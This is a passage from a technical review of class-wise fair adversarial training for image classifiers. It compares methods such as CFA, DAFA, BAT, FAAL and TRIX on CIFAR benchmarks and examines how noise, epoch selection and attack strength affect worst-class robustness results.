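The average budget may matter too. DAFA keeps it at 8/255, but CFA's rises as the network learns. Some of CFA's gain may therefore come from gradually strengthening the attack rather than from giving classes different budgets. To check this, an engineer could record CFA's average budget in every epoch and train a second network that uses that average for all classes. Wei and colleagues' test of different $\lambda_1$ values does not replace this control, because every network in it had both class budgets and a rising schedule.

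### How much could be chance

Worst-class accuracy is noisy enough to make small gains doubtful. In one training run that Wei and colleagues describe, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.1% between epochs 108 and 110, while overall robust accuracy fell from 53.2% to 52.6%. The 4.6-point rise in worst-class accuracy is larger than any gain in the table of budget-only results.

Averaging over several runs helps. For standard adversarial training, the standard deviation of worst-class accuracy over five runs was 1.3 points. If CFA's results vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is

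$$1.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.8$$

The gain of 2.7 points is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The TRADES gain of 0.8 points is less convincing, at about two and a half times its standard error of 0.3. Wei and colleagues also chose the best epoch partly by its worst-class accuracy. This favors any method whose results fluctuate more from epoch to epoch, and they do not report how much the results with class budgets fluctuated.

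Lee and colleagues found that DAFA improved TRADES by 2.3, 2.2 and 2.6 points on three network designs, using three runs for each. The loss of 3.0 points in standard adversarial training is also large compared with the reported standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.9. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the main pattern, although it could account for much of the difference between a gain of 0.8 and one of 2.3.

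### The same rule with its sign reversed

A direct test would use one codebase and change only whether vulnerable classes get smaller or larger budgets. None of the papers by Wei, Xu, Lee or Medi and their colleagues reports such a comparison. Lee and colleagues come closest, running both CFA and DAFA in CFA's training setup with TRADES. CFA's class budgets and class robustness weights, without weight averaging, raised worst-class robust accuracy from 20.4% to 22.6%, close to the gain Wei and colleagues found. The full DAFA method reached 29.7%. But DAFA's result includes its loss weights, which account for most of its improvement, and the two methods calculate their settings from different measurements.

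DAFA's formula makes the reversal easy. If $W_i$ is the usual weight for class $i$, the reversed weight is

$$W_i' = 2 - W_i$$

Reversing the budgets, so that above-average ones become below-average and vice versa, keeps the average multiplier at 1. In the earlier example with three classes, the budgets of 11.2/255, 6.7/255 and 6.1/255 would become 4.8/255, 9.3/255 and 9.9/255. The experiment should compare networks trained with the original budgets, the reversed budgets and 8/255 for every class, with equal loss weights for all classes. Because the loss function appears to matter so much, the experiment should include both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

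With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, detecting a difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about seven runs per setting. Testing three budget rules with two training methods therefore requires 42 networks. An engineer should use validation images to choose the best epoch, report results for the last epoch as well, and test every network at 8/255 with AutoAttack or A3.

A smaller follow-up could separate the effect of a class's own budget from the effect of its neighbours' budgets. It would train cats at 6/255 or 10/255, pair each choice with 6/255 or 10/255 for dogs, deer, birds and frogs, and keep the other classes at 8/255. If cats do best at 10/255 whatever their neighbours' budgets, they need stronger attacks in training. If they do best whenever their neighbours train at 6/255, their own budget matters less than their neighbours' budgets.

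## Testing whether the new budgets helped

Sun and colleagues found that BAT, the method that stops each training attack at the decision boundary, made the worst class of CIFAR-10 more robust than TRADES did. But in tests by Lee and colleagues, BAT made the worst class less robust. An engineer can guard against such conflicting results by choosing the test procedure before training any networks with a new budget rule.

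### A test procedure

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Attack every class with the same test budget, usually 8/255 | A class looks more robust because its test became easier |
| Use a strong attack, such as AutoAttack or A3 | The network looks robust because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist |
| Report clean and robust accuracy for every class | The worst class improves, but other classes lose far more |
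| Train each method with several random seeds | A lucky training run looks like a better method |
| Choose the epoch on held-out images | The chosen epoch happens to suit the test images |

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Lee and colleagues used three seeds and averaged the last five epochs of each run, which they describe as effectively averaging over 15 models. But networks from neighbouring epochs of the same run share nearly all their training, so these 15 give much less information than 15 separate runs would.

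A comparison should evaluate every method by the same rules. Lee and colleagues averaged results over five epochs for most methods, but for FRL they reported the results with the highest worst-class robust accuracy, which probably makes FRL look better relative to the others.

### BAT under two attacks

Sun and colleagues used 20-step PGD for their main comparison and put their AutoAttack results in the supplementary material. Lee and colleagues later retrained BAT with three seeds and tested it with A3. Medi and colleagues did the same with five seeds. The table shows accuracies in percent, with each arrow going from the TRADES result to the BAT result.

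| Dataset | Test | Average clean | Worst-class clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.2 → 87.1 | 63.7 → 74.1 | 52.6 → 55.5 | 26.2 → 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | A3, three seeds | 82.0 → 87.2 | 65.7 → 74.0 | 49.8 → 45.9 | 21.3 → 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | A3, five seeds | 82.2 → 86.9 | 66.2 → 73.4 | 49.7 → 46.0 | 23.1 → 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 55.9 → 59.8 | 19.0 → 21.0 | 27.1 → 29.1 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
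| CIFAR-100 | A3, three seeds | 58.3 → 62.8 | 16.8 → 22.4 | 25.6 → 23.4 | 1.3 → 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | A3, five seeds | 58.1 → 62.0 | 17.2 → 22.6 | 25.6 → 23.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| STL-10 | A3, three seeds | 61.1 → 59.1 | 39.3 → 36.8 | 31.4 → 23.4 | 7.7 → 3.2 |
| STL-10 | A3, five seeds | 61.3 → 59.4 | 38.1 → 36.0 | 29.9 → 24.2 | 7.6 → 3.7 |

BAT raised clean accuracy in every test on both CIFAR datasets, but it lowered robust accuracy under A3. On STL-10, it lowered all four figures.

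### Attack, schedule or code

The training schedule does not explain the reversal. In the three-seed comparison on CIFAR-10, BAT trained for 200 epochs and TRADES for 110, so Lee and colleagues also compared the two methods on equal schedules. Worst-class robust accuracy was 17.8% for BAT and 20.9% for TRADES when both used BAT's schedule, and 17.6% for BAT and 21.3% for TRADES when both used the shorter one.

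Lee and colleagues are also unlikely to have implemented BAT incorrectly. They used its original code, and their network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (87.2% on average and 74.0% on the worst class) nearly matches the 87.1% and 74.1% that Sun and colleagues reported.

The remaining possible explanation is the attack. Between the PGD test and the A3 test with BAT's schedule, worst-class robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points for TRADES and by 11.9 for BAT. These figures come from different networks, but *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports a similar pattern within one set of experiments. Its method and BAT had comparable worst-class robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, but BAT was well behind under both AutoAttack and a 30-step Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. Running PGD for longer evidently did not expose BAT's weakness.

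BAT's uniform term, which acts like label smoothing, offers a possible explanation. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, whose derivatives with respect to the network's scores are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial f^y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial f^j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. The attack therefore pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a network is 82% sure that an image shows a cat. If it gives dogs 15% and the other eight classes 3% in total, five-sixths of the push goes towards "dog". If smoothing has evened out the wrong classes, so that dogs get 3% and the others 15% in total, only a sixth does. The C&W attack compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong score alone, so it still concentrates on dogs. This would account for the results,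 though it remains untested.

The choice of attack can also change the size of a lead without reversing it. *WAT* (2023), by Li and Liu, presents a method that adjusts each class's weight according to results on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the method's smallest lead over any rival in worst-class robust accuracy was 2.8 points under PGD with 100 steps, 2.0 under C&W and 0.9 under AutoAttack.

### A baseline with the same clean accuracy

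BAT raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, much as giving less weight to the robustness term does in TRADES. Lee and colleagues tested several values of this weight on CIFAR-10 with A3, using the 110-epoch schedule from one of their BAT tests.

| Method | Average clean accuracy (%) | Worst-class clean accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
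| TRADES, weight 1 | 87.8 | 74.7 | 43.7 | 16.0 |
| BAT | 86.7 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 17.6 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.0 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 21.1 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |

BAT lies between the first and third rows on every measure. Interpolating linearly between those two rows at BAT's average clean accuracy gives an average robust accuracy of 45.7% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 18.0%, both within half a point of BAT's actual figures. TRADES with a weight of around 2 would therefore probably give about the same results, without boundary examples or a uniform term.

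Sun and colleagues compared BAT with TRADES at a weight of 1, where the two had almost the same average clean accuracy. Under PGD, BAT led by 9.4 points on the worst class. In the A3 table, the lead is 1.6 points, and BAT's clean accuracy is lower.

The usual TRADES weight of 6 is a poor baseline for a method that aims to help the worst class. Lowering it to 3 raises worst-class clean accuracy by 4.9 points and barely reduces worst-class robust accuracy. A new budget rule should have to beat TRADES at several weights, in comparisons between networks with similar clean accuracy.

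### Choosing the epoch

In standard adversarial training, worst-class accuracy can change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs while the average changes by less than one. In the run mentioned earlier, overall robust accuracy was highest at epoch 108, but the worst class was 4.6 points better at epoch 110. Researchers usually keep the epoch with the best average, which here would have meant losing those 4.6 points to gain 0.6 overall. Wei and colleagues therefore choose the epoch by the sum of overall and worst-class accuracy.

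Choosing the epoch on the test images inflates the result. If worst-class accuracy varied randomly around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of 20 independent epochs would on average score 4.7 points above that level. Some of the chosen epoch's advantage could be real, because the decision boundary moves between epochs and a later network may be better on cats. The rest would be luck with those images and would disappear on new ones. Choosing the epoch on held-out images and then testing it once removes this luck from the reported figure while keeping any real improvement.

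### Fairness-aware weight averaging

Averaging the network's weights over many epochs makes the choice of epoch matter less. The ordinary method, an exponential moving average (EMA), blends the latest weights into a running average after every epoch. CFA's version, fairness-aware weight averaging (FAWA), applies the 20% threshold for the worst class mentioned earlier:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.85\,\bar\theta + 0.15\,\theta \quad \text{if } \min_c R_c \ge 0.2$$

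Here $\theta$ is the latest set of weights, $\bar\theta$ is the average, and $R_c$ is the robust accuracy of class $c$ on held-out images. The five most recent accepted epochs make up about 56% of the average. With FAWA, worst-class accuracy changed by less than a point between consecutive epochs.

The table gives worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are AutoAttack results from Wei and colleagues, and the last two are A3 results from Lee and colleagues.

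| Training method | No averaging (%) | EMA (%) | FAWA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 20.1 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| TRADES | 21.7 | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 17.2 | 18.3 | 19.9 |
| TRADES with CFA's class settings | 22.6 | 23.2 | 27.6 |
| TRADES with DAFA | 29.7 | 30.0 | 30.5 |

In the first three rows, FAWA beat EMA by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the worst class and lowered average robust accuracy by at most 0.3. FAWA's effect was much larger with CFA's class settings. The complete CFA method beat plain TRADES by 7.2 points in that test. The class budgets and robustness weights accounted for 2.2 of those points, and the averaging accounted for 5.0. Crediting the whole gain to class budgets would overstate their effect more than threefold.

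FAWA added little to DAFA, perhaps because most of DAFA's epochs already passed the 20% threshold. If every epoch passes, FAWA is the same as EMA.

The CIFAR-10 held-out set has only 100 images per class, which is small for estimating worst-class accuracy. Even if only one class were in doubt, a network whose true worst-class accuracy is 24% would score below 20% about one time in seven, and a network at 17% would score 20% or higher about one time in four. On CIFAR-100, where worst-class accuracy is close to zero, Lee and colleagues found that replacing EMA with FAWA in CFA lowered average robust accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5% and raised worst-class accuracy only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

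### How much 1,000 images can show

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If a network's true accuracy on a class is $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For $a = 0.25$ and $n = 1000$, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Training with more seeds doesn't reduce it, because every network is tested on the same 1,000 images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the standard error at the same accuracy is 4.3 points, and one image changes the accuracy by one point. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, BAT scored 6% and TRADES scored 3%, a difference of three images.

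Testing two networks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because the images on which they agree cancel out. Suppose BAT got 80 cat images wrong that TRADES got right, and 45 right that TRADES got wrong. The difference is 3.5 points, as in the A3 results on CIFAR-10, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{80 + 45}/1000$, or 1.1 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of images would give a standard error of 1.8 points. Researchers can calculate the smaller figure only if they save the outcome for each image.

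### Why the lowest score is too low

The lowest measured accuracy tends to fall below the true accuracy of the worst class. Let $\hat a_c$ be the measured accuracy of class $c$ and $a_c$ its true accuracy. The lowest measurement can never exceed the measurement for the class that is truly the worst, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_c \hat a_c\right] \le \min_c a_c$$

If all ten classes of CIFAR-10 had a true robust accuracy of 25%, the lowest measured class accuracy would average about 23%. With 100 classes at the same true accuracy and 100 images for each, it would average about 15%, so a network that was equally robust on every class would seem to have a ten-point gap between its mean and its worst class.

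The bias is largest when several classes are almost equally weak, because any of them can score lowest by chance. The test therefore understates worst-class accuracy more for a method that makes cats about as robust as dogs and birds than for one that leaves cats much weaker, which puts the methods that spread robustness most evenly at a disadvantage.

Averaging over seeds has a similar effect. If cats score 20% and dogs 24% in one run, and the reverse in another, the worst-class accuracy is 20% in both runs, but each class averages 22%. An engineer who trains a single network gets a worst-class accuracy of 20%, while the equal averages show that neither class is consistently worse. A table of every class's accuracy in every run lets readers calculate both figures. If an engineer also picks the worst class on held-out images and then measures it on the test images, the estimate for that class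 is unbiased.

### The ρ score

*WAT* also introduced a score, $\rho$, that combines the change in worst-class accuracy with the change in average accuracy. If $W$ and $A$ are the baseline's worst-class and average accuracy, and $W'$ and $A'$ are those of the new method, the version in the tables of Lee and colleagues is

$$\rho = \frac{W' - W}{W} + \frac{A' - A}{A}$$

A positive score means that the relative gain on one measure outweighs any relative loss on the other. For BAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under A3,

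$$\rho = \frac{17.82 - 21.31}{21.31} + \frac{45.89 - 49.80}{49.80} = -0.164 - 0.079 = -0.24$$

Lee and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign between the two terms, which would reward a method for lowering the average and improve BAT's score to −0.09. Medi and colleagues report inconsistent scores. For robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, their −0.12 for BAT fits the minus sign, but their 0.17 for WAT fits the plus sign. It is safer to recalculate $\rho$ from the accuracies before comparing it between papers.

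Dividing by the baseline makes the score unstable when the worst class is near zero. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1.33% to 2.33%, a gain of one image, and scored 0.73. On CIFAR-10, it gained 9.2 points, or 92 images, but scored only 0.42. The division also determines how large a loss in average accuracy a gain on the worst class can offset. With the CIFAR-10 baseline, one point on the worst class offsets a loss of 2.3 points on average. With the CIFAR-100 baseline, it offsets a loss of 19 points from an average of 25.6%. The score is undefined if the baseline's worst class is at exactly 0%, as Ahn found for seven of eight training methods on CIFAR-100.

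### Measuring classes without an attack

Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so an attack-free measure such as GF-Score, by Shah and colleagues, would be useful for checking many networks. It builds on the GREAT Score of Li, Chen and Ho, which is about 2,000 times faster than testing with attacks, and calculates a separate result for each class. An image with correct label $y$ scores

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \; \max\left\{ \sigma_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} \sigma_j(x),\; 0 \right\}$$

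where $\sigma_j(x)$ is the network's confidence in class $j$, between 0 and 1. An image that the network misclassifies scores zero. If the network's confidence is 0.7 for the correct class and 0.3 for the runner-up, the score is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The class score is the average over the class's images, which can be real photographs or the output of an image generator.

Shah and colleagues tested five ImageNet models in addition to the 17 CIFAR-10 models described earlier. Two of the five scored 0.000 on their weakest class, although their averages over all classes were well above zero. But ImageNet has only 50 standard test images per class, so each class's score is noisy, and the lowest of 1,000 noisy scores is likely to be too low.

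Shah and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, there is a 95% probability that every measured class score is within 0.069 of its true value, and that the measured gap between the highest and lowest classes is within about 0.14 of the true gap. Three of the 17 CIFAR-10 models have measured gaps of 0.11 to 0.13, so the bound doesn't rule out that their classes are equal. The bound is cautious, so the real errors are probably smaller.

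A bigger difficulty is that the score depends on a network's confidence as well as its robustness. Two of the CIFAR-10 models have nearly the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 66.4% and 66.1%, but average scores of 0.222 and 0.086. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by the same positive number leaves every prediction and the decision boundary unchanged, but it changes the confidences and therefore the score. Shah and colleagues describe the score as a certified lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction. It can guarantee that bound only if something also limits how quickly the network's confidence changes between nearby images. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose when confidences are poorly calibrated, and that generated images must resemble the real data.

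To make networks more comparable, GF-Score rescales their outputs by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that the ranking of models by score best matches their ranking by clean accuracy. This raised the score's rank correlation with published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 from 0.66 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method assumes that more robust models also tend to have higher clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 BAT raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy under A3. GF-Score can help an engineer find weak classes quickly in an existing model, but comparing budget rules still requires a strong attack.

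## Comparing class budgets with other remedies

The perturbation budget is one of several training settings that can differ between classes. An engineer can also give some classes more weight in the loss, choose which wrong class each attack aims at, or penalise the network for repeatedly confusing the same classes. These remedies are alternatives to class budgets, though several published methods use both. In DAFA, which uses both budgets and loss weights, most of the improvement on the worst class usually comes from the loss weights.

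### Weighting the loss by class

Giving cats a loss weight of 1.4 multiplies the loss on every cat image by 1.4, so cats have more influence on each update of the network. The attacks stay the same, and the multiplication adds almost no computation. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

WAT (worst-class adversarial training), the method of Li and Liu, attacks a set of held-out images and raises the weights of classes with high loss. It uses no-regret dynamics, a family of rules that over many rounds do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The standard rule of this kind is

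$$w_c \leftarrow \frac{w_c\, e^{\eta L_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}$$

where $L_c$ is the loss of class $c$ and $\eta$ sets the speed. With $\eta = 0.5$, a loss of 2 for cats and 1 for cars multiplies the weight of cats relative to cars by 1.65 in one round and by 7.4 in four. WAT needs images that the network cannot train on, and computation to attack them.

FAAL (fairness-aware adversarial learning), from 2024, recalculates the class weights for every batch. It finds the mix of classes that would give the network the highest loss, within a limit on how far the mix may depart from an even one, and trains on that mix. Without the limit, all the weight would go to a single class. Recalculating for every batch keeps the weights close to the network's current performance, but they are noisy because a batch of 128 images contains only about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class, or one or two from each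 CIFAR-100 class.

FAAL can repair an existing network quickly. Jin and colleagues started from a large TRADES-trained network whose worst-class robust accuracy was 23.2% under AutoAttack. Two epochs of FAAL raised this to 35.4% and left average robust accuracy almost unchanged at 52.5%. FRL also reached 35.4%, but took 80 epochs and lowered the average to 50.0%. An epoch of FAAL took 921 seconds, compared with 664 for TRADES. Some of the extra time may come from perturbing the network's weights during training, a separate technique called adversarial weight perturbation that this version of FAAL included.

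### Why extra weight did not simply help deer

The effect of reweighting depends on which part of the loss gets the extra weight. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to boundary error on deer, boundary error fell but clean error rose. A larger budget had lowered boundary error without raising clean error.

As in the earlier example with cats, a network can lower its boundary error by misclassifying more unperturbed deer images, which raises clean error and leaves robust error unchanged.

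The robustness term in TRADES allows this because it doesn't use the label, so a network can keep the term low by making the same wrong prediction on clean and perturbed images. DAFA avoids the problem by applying its class weights to the other term, the cross-entropy on clean images, which depends on the label.

### Weights and budgets inside DAFA

Lee and colleagues measured the two parts of DAFA separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives worst-class robust accuracy under the A3 attack, starting with the same training method without either part.

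| Training method and network | Neither (%) | Loss weights (%) | Loss weights and budgets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ResNet18 | 21.3 | 28.1 | 30.5 |
| TRADES, PreActResNet18 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 30.9 |
| TRADES, WRN28 | 26.2 | 30.3 | 34.2 |
| Standard adversarial training | 18.3 | 25.5 | 21.8 |

For ResNet18, the loss weights contribute 6.8 of the 9.2 points gained, and the budgets add the other 2.4. Average robust accuracy falls only slightly, from 49.8% to 49.4% with the weights alone and to 49.1% with both.

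Budgets matter more in WRN28, the largest of these networks, where they add 3.9 points to the gain from the weights. This may be because a larger network can more easily fit the stronger attacks on vulnerable classes, but that is a guess, since the comparison includes only one large network.

In standard adversarial training, the loss weights work better without DAFA's larger budgets for vulnerable classes. The weights alone raise worst-class clean accuracy from 64.6% to 69.1% and also improve robustness, but adding the budgets removes half of the robustness gain. This agrees with the earlier result that the budgets hurt when used without the weights.

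Loss weights also work with other settings. Lee and colleagues applied the full DAFA method to TRADES with robustness weights of 1, 3, 6 and 9, which improved worst-class robust accuracy by 4.6 to 9.2 points. At a weight of 3, DAFA reached 84.6% average clean accuracy and 27.4% worst-class robust accuracy. These were 2.5 and 6.1 points higher than with ordinary TRADES at the usual weight of 6, but average robust accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

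### Choosing the class that the attack aims at

An ordinary, untargeted attack tends to push an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. A targeted attack pushes it towards a class chosen in advance. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, choose the target according to how often the network wrongly predicts each class:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\text{images of other classes that the network labels } c}{\text{all misclassified images}}$$

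If the network labels 250 of 1,000 misclassified images "cat", the cat class has a score of 0.25. To choose a target for an attack, the program sets the score of the image's own class to zero, rescales the other scores to sum to 1, and uses them as probabilities. If the dog class has a score of 0.15, an attack on a dog image targets "cat" with probability 0.25/0.85, or about 29%. This trains the network to resist attacks toward the classes it most often predicts by mistake.

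Several robust CIFAR-10 networks predicted "cat" too often, as one might expect. They also often predicted "airplane" for images of other classes, although airplanes are fairly resistant to attack. A rule based only on each class's own accuracy would miss these false airplane predictions.

FAIR-TAT also sets class budgets, using CFA's formula, so the fairest test of its targeting is to compare CFA with and without it. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, adding targeting raised CFA's worst-class robust accuracy from 25.2% to 26.9% with TRADES and from 22.8% to 24.6% with standard adversarial training. Worst-class clean accuracy rose more, by 3.2 and 3.9 points, while average robust accuracy fell slightly. A weaker training attack would tend to have a similar effect on clean accuracy.

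On CIFAR-100, Medi and colleagues found that FAIR-TAT raised the worst-class robust accuracy of TRADES from 2.0% to 8.9% under PGD. In their later tests for *TRIX*, with the same network design but the stronger A3 attack, accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, FAIR-TAT still raised worst-class accuracy by 4.2 points under A3.

FAIR-TAT's printed formula for targeted PGD adds the gradient of the loss for the target class, which would push the image away from the target. Its algorithm correctly minimises that loss, so implementations should follow the algorithm.

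### Mixing two kinds of attack

TRIX uses untargeted attacks only for vulnerable classes. According to its main text, it calculates class weights from clean images. According to its appendix, however, it uses clean images only to choose the type of attack during the first 70 epochs, and the budgets and loss weights it uses afterwards come from attacked images, as in DAFA.

The ablations suggest that the mixture of attacks has a small and inconsistent effect. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, it raised the worst-class robust accuracy of TRADES from 26.8% to 28.2%. With class budgets added to both versions, the mixture lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.7%. With loss weights added as well, it raised accuracy from 36.5% to 38.9%. These differences are small, and noise in worst-class figures could explain much of the pattern. The loss weights had a clearer effect, adding 8.2 points with the mixture and 5.3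 without it.

Medi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for mixing attacks. They compare untargeted training to separating one class from all the others and targeted training to separating two classes. Their theorem states that the first task needs much larger network weights when there are many classes. The proof doesn't establish this, so the case for TRIX rests on its experiments. The proof spaces the classes evenly along a line. For a class at either end, the nearest class sets the strictest requirement, and meeting it also meets the rest. For a class in the middle, no single linear score can separate it from the classes on both sides, however large the weights.

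### Penalising the pattern of confusions

Jin and colleagues work with the whole table of mistakes instead of one number per class. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of attacked images of class $j$ that the network labels $i$, with zeros on the diagonal. The sum of column $j$ is then the robust error of class $j$, and the largest column sum is the worst-class robust error. They prove a bound of the form

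$$\text{worst-class robust error} \le \nu\,\|C\|_2 + \text{a term for the network and training set}$$

where $C$ now comes from the training images and can also count narrow successes as mistakes. The spectral norm $\|C\|_2$ is the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. The last term grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images.

Suppose cats, dogs and cars each have a robust error of 40%, split evenly between the two wrong answers. The spectral norm is then 0.40. Now suppose the network labels half of cats as dogs and half of dogs as cats, and makes every other mistake 5% of the time. The average error is still 40%, but the error is now 55% for cats and dogs and 10% for cars, and the norm rises to 0.51. Penalising the norm therefore discourages concentrated errors.

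The penalty can't use the table directly because the number of mistakes changes in whole steps, which leaves no gradient for training. Jin and colleagues instead use a smooth loss for each kind of mistake, weighted by how strongly that mistake affects the norm. In the second example, a cat mistaken for a dog counts about five times as much as a cat mistaken for a car, whereas a class weight would count both equally.

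The constant $\nu$ is a weak point in the theory. For ten classes, it never exceeded 1.16 in a million random matrices, but mistakes in random matrices tend to be spread fairly evenly. If only one class is ever misclassified, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, its error is three times the spectral norm. The norm is least informative when a single class is far worse than the rest.

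In practice, a PreActResNet18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the penalty had higher average and worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack (49.7% and 34.9%) than TRADES (49.1% and 20.7%) or FAAL with TRADES (48.5% and 33.6%). But the result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. In a related test, strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gave worst-class accuracies of 24.4%, 33.8% and 30.1%. Jin and colleagues say they built the method on TRADES, but the figures reported at zero strength are exactly those of standard adversarial training, so there is some doubt about the right baseline.

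The penalty makes each epoch about 50% slower than with TRADES. As with FAAL, an engineer can avoid most of this extra time by fine-tuning an existing network. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the large TRADES network's worst-class accuracy from 23.2% to 36.3% and its average accuracy from 52.5% to 53.5%.

### When training accuracy points to the wrong class

Jin and colleagues also found that class accuracies on training and test images diverge in an adversarially trained WRN-28-10. The class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images was not the one with the lowest on the test images. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL made the two sets of accuracies agree even less.

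This problem affects any rule that relies on training accuracy, not only CFA. If memorised images make cats look more resistant than they are, CFA gives them a larger budget, DAFA tends to give them a smaller one, and FAAL gives them less weight.

Measuring accuracy on held-out images shows how well the network handles new images, but doesn't by itself keep training and held-out accuracy from diverging. Jin and colleagues group FRL with methods steered by training performance, yet Xu and colleagues designed it to measure errors on held-out images. The divergence probably occurs because extra weight makes the network fit the favoured classes' training images more closely, which may not help as much on new ones. The confusion penalty can have the same problem because it also uses mistakes on training images, though it kept training and held-out accuracy closer together.

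Measurements on held-out images are noisier, so two classes with similar scores can swap ranks. A sensible compromise is to calculate the settings from the training images, but check the class ranking on held-out images before applying those settings. If the worst classes in the two rankings differ by more than noise can explain, the held-out ranking is the better one to use.

### Seven methods side by side

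*TRIX*, by Medi and colleagues, has the broadest comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method over five random seeds, using TRADES as the base, and tested it with the A3 attack at 8/255.

| Method | What differs by class | Average clean (%) | Worst-class clean (%) | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Nothing | 82.2 | 66.2 | 49.7 | 23.1 |
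| FRL | Loss weights, budgets | 82.9 | 71.9 | 45.3 | 26.7 |
| CFA | Budgets, robustness weights | 79.7 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| WAT | Loss weights | 80.0 | 70.2 | 46.2 | 28.8 |
| FAIR-TAT | Attack targets, budgets | 79.5 | 68.0 | 50.3 | 28.1 |
| DAFA | Loss weights, budgets | 81.9 | 67.9 | 49.5 | 30.2 |
| TRIX | Loss weights, budgets, attack types | 82.7 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 32.7 |

FRL and WAT improve the worst class but lower average robust accuracy by about four points. CFA and FAIR-TAT raise average robust accuracy slightly but lose more than two points of clean accuracy, though CFA's result also includes its weight averaging. DAFA and TRIX come closest to improving the worst class without a noticeable loss elsewhere.

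TRIX's lead over DAFA is less certain than the table suggests. It is 2.5 points there but only 0.7 on PreActResNet-18, a very similar network. On the larger WRN-28-10, TRIX reached 34.6% on the worst class and DAFA 33.2%. But Lee and colleagues had already reported 34.2% for DAFA on a network of that type. Their plain TRADES baseline also had an average robust accuracy of 54.0%, higher than TRIX's 52.1% in the later tests. Some of TRIX's lead may therefore come from its competitors being trained under less favourable settings.

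*TRIX* is also inconsistent about how its results were chosen. The main text describes averages over the last five epochs of a 110-epoch run, while the appendix describes 150 epochs and results chosen from the final checkpoints for the highest worst-class robust accuracy. Picking the highest value of such a noisy measure inflates it. In addition, every method in the table except TRADES comes from a paper that tested its own proposal, and no independent group has run all seven.

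FAAL and the confusion penalty are missing from the comparison. Jin and colleagues tested both alongside CFA and WAT, but they didn't test DAFA or TRIX. Their TRADES baseline had a worst-class robust accuracy of 20.7%, 2.4 points lower than the TRADES baseline in the table, so ranking methods across the two sets of results would be unreliable.

### Larger networks and harder datasets

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-100, the highest worst-class robust accuracy in the *TRIX* comparison was 2.9%, compared with 1.5% for TRADES, a difference of one or two test images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, Medi and colleagues instead averaged robust accuracy over the worst fifth of the classes. TRADES scored 1.2%, DAFA 2.2% and TRIX 3.0%, so even the best of the three left those classes almost unprotected.

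Jin and colleagues used full-size ImageNet photographs, but only for ordinary training without attacks. Their penalty raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest group of classes from 59.4% to 62.3% and left the overall average at 77.8%. The penalty can therefore run at that scale, but adversarial training is a much harder task.

They also fine-tuned stronger networks trained on images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The table shows AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in design and training method as well as data, so the first comparison is rough.

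| Network | Training data | Penalty | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | No | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | With 1 million generated images | No | 61.0 | 33.8 |
| WRN-28-10 | With 1 million generated images | Yes | 60.5 | 37.8 |
| WRN-70-16 | With 1 million generated images | No | 63.3 | 35.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | With 1 million generated images | Yes | 62.7 | 39.3 |

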